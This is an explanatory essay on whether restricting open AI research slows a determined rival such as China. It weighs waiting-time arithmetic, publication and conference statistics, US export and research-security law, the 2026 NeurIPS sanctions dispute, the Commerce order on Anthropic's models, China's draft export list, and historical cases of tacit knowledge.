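# Can restricting access to open AI research slow a determined adversary?

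## What is the argument that restrictions cannot slow a determined rival?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has had strong norms of openness. Researchers post their papers where anyone can read them, many add the code and data, and some companies give away the trained models too. Open AI research consists of the papers, code, datasets and models that anyone may read or download. Governments and companies now and then propose to keep some of it from a rival. Any rule or decision that does so is an access restriction: secrecy, an export control, exclusion from conferences or joint projects, delayed publication, a refusal to release a model. The standing objection is that none of this does much against a determined adversary, meaning a rival with skilled staff, money and the will to try several routes at once, illegal ones included. Such a rival is usually a state or a firm with a state behind it,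 and in the current debate it is nearly always China. (Beijing has its own version of the question. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, cites reports that it is considering tighter controls on the export of China's best models.)

In 2026 the dispute is mostly about models. On 16 July the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 for anyone to download. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had overtaken the American company Anthropic's most advanced model on a widely watched coding leaderboard. American officials and companies are arguing over whether US developers should be allowed to release their best models in the same way.

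Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues against restriction on the grounds that innovation now comes from Silicon Valley, Shenzhen, Seoul, Bangalore and Munich, so a strategy of controlling a few points of access no longer fits. On this view, ending American releases would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The main evidence is that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This is good evidence of whose models people use, but much weaker evidence of whether American releases affect how soon China reaches a given capability.

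Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes the opposite view. Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, it argues, and what holds them back is a shortage of compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. They stay close by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and harvesting the outputs of American models. If the US and its allies closed those channels, Anthropic thinks they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. (Anthropic sells access to models it does not release, so it has a commercial stake in the answer.)

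Both texts are much more about chips and models than papers. An op-ed in The Hill opposing a US bill to ban trade in AI technology with China applies the argument to research. According to the op-ed, nobody can reasonably stop widely available software, data or findings from reaching China, so a ban that seriously tried to do so would also slow open science in America.

### What can be withheld

Papers come first, and they give away less than one might think. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that AI researchers often leave out the models, data and source code that a straightforward replication would need. A laboratory can publish the paper and keep the code, or publish both and keep the dataset. It can also publish everything six months late, or send it only to chosen readers. Whittlestone and Ovadya sort these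 choices by content, timing and distribution. Proposals to use them against misuse are older still: Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas and licensed access through a central body. (US export controls normally leave alone research meant for open publication, under a rule known as the fundamental research exclusion.)

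A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines without paying for the training. Open weights are those the developer has published for download, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nobody can close an open model again. With hosted access, customers instead use the model through the developer's servers and never hold the weights. The developer can cut off a customer at any time but cannot take back the answers the customer has already collected. Those answers can be used to train another model so that it takes on some of the first model's abilities, which is called distillation. Another article in Just Security argues that closed models therefore leak too, so a government that consistently treated possible leakage as grounds for restriction would end up blocking American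 AI from everyone.

Laboratories also hold know-how that they never publish. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define "algorithmic insights" as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some of this knowledge is in code and internal documents, and some is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or from colleagues and never fully write down. A good idea can leak more easily than a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines, because it may fit in a few sentences. Experts at the RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

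That leaves contact between people: hiring, visits, conferences, joint projects. Governments restrict contact partly because tacit knowledge travels that way and hardly any other.

Compute comes up in every version of the dispute, but it differs from research because a paper can be copied for free, while an advanced chip takes an entire industry to make. The record of chip controls, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence by itself of what withholding a paper would do.

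### Stopping, delaying and raising costs

People who say that restrictions "don't work" may mean that they don't stop a rival from ever getting a capability, that they don't delay the rival, or that they don't even make the capability more expensive. Hardly anyone in the 2026 dispute claims that restriction can stop China for good. Just Security accepts that export controls may "buy time" and complicate a rival's path, but denies that they can determine who leads. Anthropic is asking for a year or two. The two positions on delay are closer than their tone suggests, but they still disagree about how much time restrictions can buy and what that time would be for.

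Forcing a rival to use more resources can slow it if it is short of one of them, though this would be the weakest aim for restrictions against a rival with plenty of everything. Anthropic argues that finding better algorithms takes a great deal of compute, because laboratories find them by running experiments. If so, a Chinese laboratory that has to rediscover a withheld method uses chips it would otherwise have used for training, which causes some delay.

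A restriction should be judged by the counterfactual delay, which is how much later the adversary gets a capability than it would have without the restriction. Nobody observes this delay directly, but people can observe the replication lag, the time between one developer's advance and another's equal result. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts that lag at about six and a half months for the best Chinese models. Restrictions can't be credited with the whole lag, since the US also has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and its companies earn far more. But even a short lag doesn't prove that restrictions fail, because there might have been no lag without them. Anthropic believes that without chip controls, China could have matched or passed the American frontier (the most capable models existing at a given time).

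A delay is meaningful if it lasts long enough for somebody to make use of it. In December 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they were withholding the methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. A month of secrecy would be of little use to them, but secrecy until that summer would cover their own move, though not that of any organisation that moves later.

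How long a lead needs to be depends on what it is for. Anthropic says that a state controlling a model with a new military capability could field it in weeks, so a lead of a few months would be enough to field it first. Setting international rules for AI before a rival catches up would require a far longer lead. Often nobody says what the lead is for. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the US needs to be and getting no clear answer; the policies on offer implied "the larger, the better". Without a specific target, it is very hard to tell whether a restriction has worked.

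### The premises

Spelled out, the argument against restriction has five premises.

1. Many groups work on the same problems, so if one group withholds a result, another will soon reach it.
2. One published result is enough for everyone.
3. Copying a published result costs almost nothing.
4. The rival has researchers able to use what they read.
5. No single government has power over all the groups that might publish.

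If all five premises hold, a government that closes its own laboratories only delays the result until another group elsewhere publishes it, and the rival then uses it at once. But each premise is a matter of degree, and critics dispute different ones.

The premise that many groups are on the same track depends on independent discovery, which means reaching a result without access to the first discoverer's work. The cryptographic findings are a partial example, since OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs separately. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites press reports that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend this research. The companies answered that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from similar discoveries, an argument they took from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Her *In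 the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She still favours caution about disclosure, and objects only to slowing the research itself. However, two rich American companies with similar models are a small sample. Their findings show that leaders can duplicate one another's work, but not how far behind a rival with weaker models would be.

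Critics who want more secrecy deny that the important knowledge is widely shared. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, names model weights and "algorithmic secrets" as the two assets to guard against foreign intelligence services. If the best methods are never published, only the few groups that know them matter, however many others publish in the field. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give this view some support. They write that an insight has a "shelf life", which depends partly on how long others take to find it independently and can range from weeks to years. The premise that important knowledge is widely shared is therefore true of some methods and false of others, and anyone withholding a method would have to know which kind it was.

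The claim that copying takes almost no effort is true of files but not of tacit knowledge, and it is doubtful for a large system whose parts only its builders understand.

Almost nobody now disputes the rival's talent. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, called Chinese AI scientists and engineers genuinely innovative and warned against making policy as if their advances came solely from theft. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points to Chinese papers and technical reports whose innovations American researchers recognise. Anthropic agrees about the talent but disputes whether the rival is able to use the research, since a reader who understands a paper perfectly gains little from it without the chips to run the method. RAND's study similarly finds that stolen insights are useful only to a thief with enough compute, data and engineers. Yet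 it also notes that better algorithms can offset a shortage of hardware, which would make a withheld method more valuable to a rival with little compute than to one with plenty. A compute shortage therefore doesn't settle whether withholding research is pointless.

Supporters of alliances dispute the last premise, that any one government has limited reach. If several governments restricted their laboratories together, fewer groups would be left to publish. If Beijing restricted China's best models, as Jamison's reports suggest it might, a large source of open work would also disappear without any American action. But Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*, suggest that containment may have encouraged the open releases it was supposed to make less useful.

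Another group of critics can accept all five premises and still favour restriction. Sceptics say that somebody else will release the technology anyway, but these critics reply that a delay may still make a substantial difference if defenders use it to prepare, as they routinely do with software flaws. Whittlestone and Ovadya set out this view in 2019, after OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 and some researchers called the decision futile.

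### How the number of groups changes the delay

The effect of a restriction depends heavily on how many groups are working on the problem. Suppose that *k* groups each solve it and publish at a rate of 0.2 a year, so that any one of them alone would take five years on average. If they work independently, their rates add, so the chance that nobody has published after *t* years is e^(−0.2*kt*), and the expected wait for the first publication is 1/(0.2*k*) years. Now suppose a government restricts access to half the groups' work, so that their results never reach the rival.

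| Groups at work | Expected wait, all open | Expected wait, half closed | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Closing half the groups doubles the wait in every row, but doubling a wait of five weeks adds only five weeks. To gain at least a year, the government would have to close 46 groups in the field of 50, but only one in the field of two. Restriction is therefore more effective when fewer groups are working on a problem, so the sceptic and the advocate of secrecy may each be right about a different kind of result.

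The figures depend on three assumptions, none of them quite true. The assumption of equal skill is probably the least accurate. If one of ten groups works at a rate of 0.2 per year and the other nine each work at a tenth of that, closing the leader alone lengthens the expected wait from about 2.6 years to about 5.6. That roughly doubles the wait, as closing one of two equal groups would. A count of laboratories or papers can therefore make a field look much harder to close than it is.

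The table assumes that the groups work independently. If they are all waiting for the same new chip or missing theorem, they will finish at nearly the same time once it arrives, so closing half of them causes almost no delay. If they build on one another's partial results, closing half also slows the half that stays open, and the delay is longer than the table shows.

Assuming a constant rate leaves out both acceleration and progress. If better tools double every group's speed, each wait in the table halves, and so does each delay. The assumption also means that a group never gets closer to its goal, but a real rival may be most of the way to a result when someone else decides to withhold it.

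## How large is AI research, and how much of it could one government close?

The share of AI research that one government could close depends greatly on whether one counts all papers, well-known papers or finished models.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the fullest yearly count of AI papers. It lists about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, or some 700 a day, up from 102,000 in 2013. Journals published 124,000 of the 2024 total and conferences 62,000. Another 62,500 were in repositories such as arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for review.

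Much of this research would not interest a rival. Stanford HAI uses an automatic classifier to pick AI papers out of a general database, and the classifier includes older branches such as evolutionary computation. About 34,000 of the papers dealt with generative AI, the branch that includes language models. Reviewing just those before publication would mean reviewing more than 90 papers a day.

China accounted for 17.8 percent of the 2024 total, Europe for 11.1, India for 7.6 and the US for 7.3. For 39 percent of the papers the database had no country at all. Leaving those out raises China to about 29 percent, Europe to 18 and the US to 12. (This assumes that the unlabelled papers come from the same places as the labelled ones. Stanford HAI thinks a change in the database's records probably caused the large number of unlabelled papers, and such a change could easily have affected some countries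 more than others.)

Universities wrote 68 percent of the papers whose origin is known, government institutions 12 percent and companies 11 percent. Companies wrote about a quarter of the papers from the US and 18 percent of those from China, where government institutions wrote another 25 percent. A rule that bound only American companies would therefore not cover about three quarters of American papers, and American papers make up about an eighth of the world's total.

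AI researchers are harder to count than papers. Stanford HAI, using data from the company Zeki, puts the number of AI authors and inventors working in the US in 2025 at 220,520, followed by India with 50,460 and Germany with 48,520. The US has about 42 percent of the total for the 21 countries listed, which do not include China. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) gives China 30,000 AI researchers. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025), published the same month, gives 52,000 for 2024, up from under 10,000 in 2015. The two reports must use different definitions of a researcher, and Zeki's is probably looser than either, so the American figure is not comparable with the Chinese ones.

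A count by place of work also doesn't show where people come from. KrASIA, an Asian business news site, notes that American companies and institutions rely heavily on talent from China, so any rule that keeps research from Chinese citizens would apply to many people in American laboratories.

### The conference counts

AI researchers send much of their best work to a few large annual conferences, of which the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is probably the best known. Paper Copilot, a site that tracks conference statistics, lists 1,838 submissions for 2015. Ten years later there were 21,575, of which the organisers accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Another conference, AAAI, is larger still. It received 42,024 full papers for its 2027 meeting and accepted 5,545, according to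 张's *高分拒，低分录？* (2026). Conferences decide which papers get attention, but rejection doesn't keep a paper from readers, since its authors may have posted it in a repository months before.

In 2025 China overtook the US in papers presented at NeurIPS, and Tsinghua University in Beijing replaced Google as the top contributor, according to The Wire China, which cites AI World, a project that maps AI research. The project took every accepted paper from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for reviewing, and recorded each author's active institutional affiliations (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025, *From Beijing to San Francisco*). An author with both a university post and a company job could count for both employers. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) compares all the accepted papers of 2024 and 2025 and finds that China was both the largest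 and the fastest-growing contributor.

The count shows how often a country's institutions appear on accepted papers, not how much of the work its people did. A paper by nine people in Beijing and one in Boston counts toward both countries, and a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American figure.

A different method gave the same order at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), held in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026. Dmytro Lopushanskyy took the affiliations directly from the 5,356 accepted papers. *AI研究格局巨變*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, gives mainland China 43.7 percent, the US 31.9 and Hong Kong 7.7. Tsinghua alone had 332 papers, almost as many as Stanford and MIT together. But The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes China's share as a percentage of the output of the 50 largest contributors, not of all papers. Such a count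 would underrate any region whose research is spread over many middling universities, which may partly explain why Europe had only 5.3 percent.

BestHub's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* splits the Chinese output into 3,754 papers from universities and institutes and 1,246 from companies. These add up to 5,000, nearly the size of the whole conference, so they can hardly all be separate papers. A paper is probably counted once for each Chinese institution on it. The ratio of about three to one still shows that universities and institutes did most of the Chinese publishing, even at a conference where Alibaba and ByteDance each had well over a hundred papers.

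None of these totals measures quality, and the gap changes when quality is taken into account. American institutions had about 40 percent of the papers that ICLR's organisers chose for talks, against about 30 percent for China. Stanford HAI found that, among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, those with an American author fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while those with a Chinese author rose from 33 to 41. Citations are an imperfect measure because they take years to accumulate, so the 2024 list will change, and because they partly reflect how many people work in an area. The most serious limitation for the present question is that unpublished methods get no citations, so a laboratory could stop releasing its most valuable work and seem, by all these measures, to have become less important.

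### The narrow top

There are signs that this has happened. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and only 6 in 2024. Yet they have almost taken over the building of leading models. The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, chosen by hand for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation rates. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, Stanford HAI reports, 87 came from industry and one from a university. (Most of the others were joint projects.)

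The models on the list also come from few developers. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, which together make up 43 of the 50 US models. China had 30, including 11 from Alibaba. Epoch AI chooses which models to include, so different editors might add or remove a few, but hardly enough to turn this into a field of thousands of groups.

These companies already withhold a great deal. The most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 models, was access through an interface on the developer's servers. Developers published no training code for 80 of the models and released it as open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of some of their largest models.

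| What is counted | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024, where the country is known | 12% | 29% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Papers at ICLR 2026, 50 largest contributors | 31.9% | 43.7% |
| AI software projects on GitHub with at least 10 stars, 2025 | 31.7% | 11.0% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable models of 2025 | 50 of 95 | 30 of 95 |

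GitHub, in the fourth row, is a site for sharing code, and its stars roughly measure interest. The American share there was nearly 80 percent in 2011. The figure for China is probably too low, since many Chinese developers use domestic sites instead.

The waiting-time model used earlier gives rough delays for these shares. If a government closes a fraction *s* of the total rate of publication, the expected wait for the next open result grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The examples here start from a wait of six months and treat a country's share of papers as its share of the rate. If the US closed all its papers, 12 percent of the total, the wait would rise to about 6.8 months. If Europe did the same, the closed share would be 30 percent and the wait about 8.6 months. Using the American share of notable models, 53 percent, instead of its share of papers gives a wait of nearly 13 months.

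Only the last figure would interest a government much, and it overstates the policy's effect. American companies already keep most of their methods secret, so a new restriction would block only what they still disclose. But the calculation understates the effect if the few best American models contain nearly all the methods that China lacks.

### What American law leaves open

The US rules on research go back to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in 1985 after a national panel considered the same problem with regard to the Soviet Union. According to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, the directive is still in force and defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The government is to leave such results unrestricted as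 far as possible and to classify research that is too sensitive to share.

Export controls follow the same principle. They cover "dual-use" technology, which has both civil and military uses, and they apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under the rule on "deemed exports", an engineer who explains a controlled technique to a foreign colleague in California may need the same licence as a company that sends the blueprints abroad. This depends on the technology, the colleague's nationality and employer, and the intended use. Under the fundamental research exclusion, however, the controls don't apply to technology that arises from such research if the researchers intend to publish it. They can work on it even with citizens of countries that the US government treats as a concern. The regulations also generally exclude technology and software already published without restriction.

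Researchers lose the exclusion if they accept limits on publication, whether for national security or to protect a company's property. A university group that plans to publish a new training method therefore keeps the exclusion, but a company that develops the same method as a trade secret might need a licence to show it to some of its own staff. The American government thus has less power over open AI research than over work that companies already keep secret.

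Free speech law is another obstacle. American courts very rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a cryptography case, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, though the court allowed for regulation where national security outweighs the interest in speech. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects model weights, since nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn how a model works.

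The US government has been tightening controls on research for several years, mostly without restricting publication. In January 2021, the first Trump administration issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which kept the commitment to open research but directed agencies to protect "intellectual capital" and discourage misappropriation. The Biden administration took the same approach. Under its guidance, agencies ask universities with federal grants for more information and require them to run research security programmes. The National Science Foundation now limits funding for people and institutions involved in foreign recruitment schemes that the government considers malign. At the start of 2026, the Department of Education opened a new portal for universities to report foreign funding, and the State Department now helps examine the reports.

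Two proposals went further. A bill introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, would bar federal money for fundamental research done with a wide range of Chinese institutions, including any university that does work supporting national defence. Congress did not enact the other proposal, a draft amendment to the 2026 defence budget law, which would have made universities track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report later work with foreign entities of concern.

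Nearly all of these measures work through funding, so an American company that takes no grants can ignore most of them, as can a laboratory in Toronto or Singapore. They also govern whom a researcher may work with but don't restrict access to the resulting paper, so a reader in Shanghai could still download American papers if Congress passed the September bill.

The informal effects may be larger than the legal ones. Contact between American and Chinese researchers has shrunk without any general ban on it. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that there were now very few collaborations between the two countries, if any, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said that colleagues overreact to be safe. Ren's impression is probably too bleak for the whole field, since Times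 Higher Education reported in 2025 that China was still the US's largest AI research partner. But Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, found that joint AI work between the two countries peaked in 2019.

### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

In March 2026 NeurIPS briefly imposed a stronger restriction. The foundation that runs it is in California and must obey US sanctions, which forbid Americans to provide services to certain people and organisations. On 23 March it published its handbook for the 2026 conference, which ruled out services, including peer review and publication, for anyone representing a sanctioned entity, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). In earlier years the rule had covered only the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which Baptista of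 Reuters describes as often aimed at militants and drug traffickers. The new handbook linked to a search tool that covered many other US restrictions. The Wire China found dozens of Chinese entities in it, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those shut out.

Chinese scientific societies reacted within two days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation asked the country's computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and to submit no papers. HK01's *國際學術會議NeurIPS依美國制裁名單禁投稿 多個中國機構反擊* (2026) reports that the federation also threatened to strike NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, and that the Chinese Association of Automation said on the 26th that it would remove the conference from its own list. Some researchers outside China joined in, including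 Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, who had no tie to any listed institution but refused to referee papers.

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger body, stopped funding travel to the conference. CAST's *Statement* (2026) added that papers accepted there in 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its projects. Later that day NeurIPS withdrew the rule, ending a four-day dispute. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and explained that the link had covered far more than the law required it to enforce and that only the older, shorter list would apply.

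The reason it ended so fast is debatable. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis for people who work in AI, attributes it to China's leverage, and the conference had good reason to fear a boycott. Chinese institutions had just become its largest source of papers, and it needed many unpaid reviewers to handle over 20,000 submissions. But by the organisers' account, the broad rule was a mistake, so they could drop it without breaking any law. If the law had required the rule, they would have had to choose between losing Chinese authors and moving the conference abroad, which some researchers were already recommending.

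There is a precedent for lifting such restrictions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the US Treasury once ruled that journals needed government permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. It reversed the ruling in 2004, so the engineering society IEEE could continue reviewing and copy-editing work from Iran, Cuba and Sudan.

CAST softened its measures after the apology but kept them in place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* that CAST clarified that scholars were free to submit, that authors could apply to have 2026 papers recognised case by case, and that it would decide later about 2027. A Chinese scientist who had helped run reviewing for earlier NeurIPS conferences told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit, for fear of seeming politically incorrect at home. The scientist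 also said that CAST and other national bodies had begun asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

The rule was poorly suited to slowing China, because it would have kept papers by Huawei's researchers out of NeurIPS while leaving Huawei free to read everything NeurIPS published. Those researchers would have lost reviews, prestige and some useful conversations, and it would have been harder for everyone else to see what Huawei was doing. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that the rule as first worded would have been "pointless and self-destructive". A government could keep the conference's results from China only by closing them to all outside readers, which would mean NeurIPS was no longer an open conference.

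### Anthropic's two models

The US government has much more control over hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models, or gave access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

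Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying, so an order about foreigners took the models away from Americans too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned other developers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they might need ways to establish their users' nationality.

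The government eased the export controls in stages. It first eased them for some "trusted" American organisations on 26 June, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company began restoring access on 1 July.

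The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export control law covers transfers of technology, and hosted access does not transfer a model's weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of that law and reports doubts about whether the government has any power to decide who may use an AI system. Even so, the government's letter to one company made two of the world's most capable models unavailable everywhere on the day it arrived.

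The order worked because Anthropic had never released the models' weights, which the government could not have recalled. It lasted only 18 days, too short to show how long a rival without access would have needed to match the models. But it suggests that a government can cut off access to the most advanced models faster than to almost any other part of AI research, if the companies that make them are based in its country and have kept the models on their own servers.

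### China's draft export list

Beijing is working on a similar power over Chinese models. Jamison cited reports from the summer of 2026 that it might tighten control of its best ones. A proposal followed on 16 October, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued a draft update of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The draft had no legal force at that date. It covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS News.

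The draft would ban the export of core technologies behind large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as defence and critical infrastructure. It would restrict, but not ban, the export of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above the parameter threshold.

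A size limit is easy to check but is a crude guide to ability. A developer could stay under it by training a somewhat smaller model for longer, which is presumably why the draft also tests capabilities. The effect will also depend largely on whether officials treat posting weights for public download as an export. If they do, Chinese laboratories might have to keep their largest models at home or offer them only through their own servers, and the world's most capable open models could be limited to just under 2 trillion parameters.

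This would keep nothing from the Chinese laboratories that American restrictions are meant to slow, and it would come too late for Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

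## What does a rival need besides published research?

The argument against restriction assumes that a rival who has read a paper can do what it describes. In 1990 the innovation scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal explained why this assumption is often wrong. A firm gains from outside research only if its people can see which results matter, understand them and use them. Cohen and Levinthal called this ability absorptive capacity. It depends mainly on what the people already know, and they learn much of that by doing research themselves. A company that closes its laboratory to save money may therefore lose the ability to use anyone else's results.

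China's conference record shows that its AI researchers are well able to learn from outside research, including American papers, but a paper may not contain everything they need.

### The TEA laser

The classic case is the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. It had worked since early 1968 but stayed classified for two years. It ran at a much higher gas pressure than anyone else had managed. At high pressure, an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent the discharge across the laser instead of along it. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version once could build another in a few days.

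In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build a TEA laser. He had an unusually clear test of whether a laboratory had learned, because its laser either worked or didn't. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Staff moved in four of the twelve transfers he traced. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed.

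Some of the scientists held information back on purpose. One of the Canadians told Collins that an article always proves you have done something but never enables others to do it, and others described answering visitors' questions truthfully while volunteering nothing. But the builders also left things out because they didn't know which details mattered. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone thought insignificant at the time. Another laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Yet a second British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

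Collins did not say that copying from print was impossible. A laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and he noted that a French laboratory and a British defence laboratory had been at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. He had also picked a new, experimental field, where unwritten knowledge is easiest to see. In another case, Russian physicists measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western groups did not repeat the result until 1999, some 20 years later. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

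The British laboratories could telephone researchers in Canada. A rival state's researchers, unable to visit or telephone, would have had only the articles, which nobody managed to use. If AI research were like this, a government could let its scientists publish everything and restrict only their contacts.

### Bombs and stealth fighters

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons, drawing partly on interviews with designers. Much of the physics is public. But the designers relied on computer programs that simplified explosions, and they learned when to trust the programs by working for years beside older colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed out that countries with detailed information from earlier programmes still took years to build a bomb. They concluded that if designers retired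 without training successors, the weapon would be partly "uninvented", and a later government would have to rediscover much of what they knew. The historical evidence is weaker than for the laser, because countries also spent those years producing plutonium or enriched uranium.

In a 2019 article in *International Security*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli asked why China had not caught up with American weapons despite extensive cyber espionage. They argue that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to imitate than they were a century ago. Before the First World War, Germany quickly followed Britain in building Dreadnought battleships, largely with skills its industry already had. The parts of a stealth fighter interact in so many ways that engineers find many of the problems only when they assemble the aircraft, and what they learn stays in the organisation that did the work. According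 to Gilli and Gilli, China's J-20 still fell short of the American F-22, which had first flown more than 20 years earlier.

Two cases cannot show that complexity was the cause. Germany before 1914 was about Britain's equal as an industrial power, whereas China's aircraft industry started far behind America's, and that alone might explain much of the difference.

### How much of this applies to AI

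In AI, much of the know-how is in files. Publishing a model's weights gives a working model to anyone who downloads them. Published code also helps more than a paper does, because a program has to specify every step to run. It therefore includes details that an author would leave out of a paper, though often not the reasons for them. But code depends on the hardware it runs on. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese AI chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. A training program written for Nvidia's chips may therefore need a lot of work before it runs well on Huawei's.

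Building the next model is more like building an aircraft, because many parts have to work together. Yet AI laboratories have copied each other faster than Collins's lasers would suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, gives two examples. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, while knowing little more than the outline of its design. The copy scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original, and took roughly half the computation to train. The second example is OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of its release, and Ho has heard that Anthropic needed about two weeks from the announcement.

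In both cases it helped the copiers to know that success was possible, because that justified the expense. A company that sells a model reveals that such a model can be built, however little it publishes. The two examples may make copying look easier than it is, though, because failed attempts seldom leave a record. Collins heard of a British group that built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

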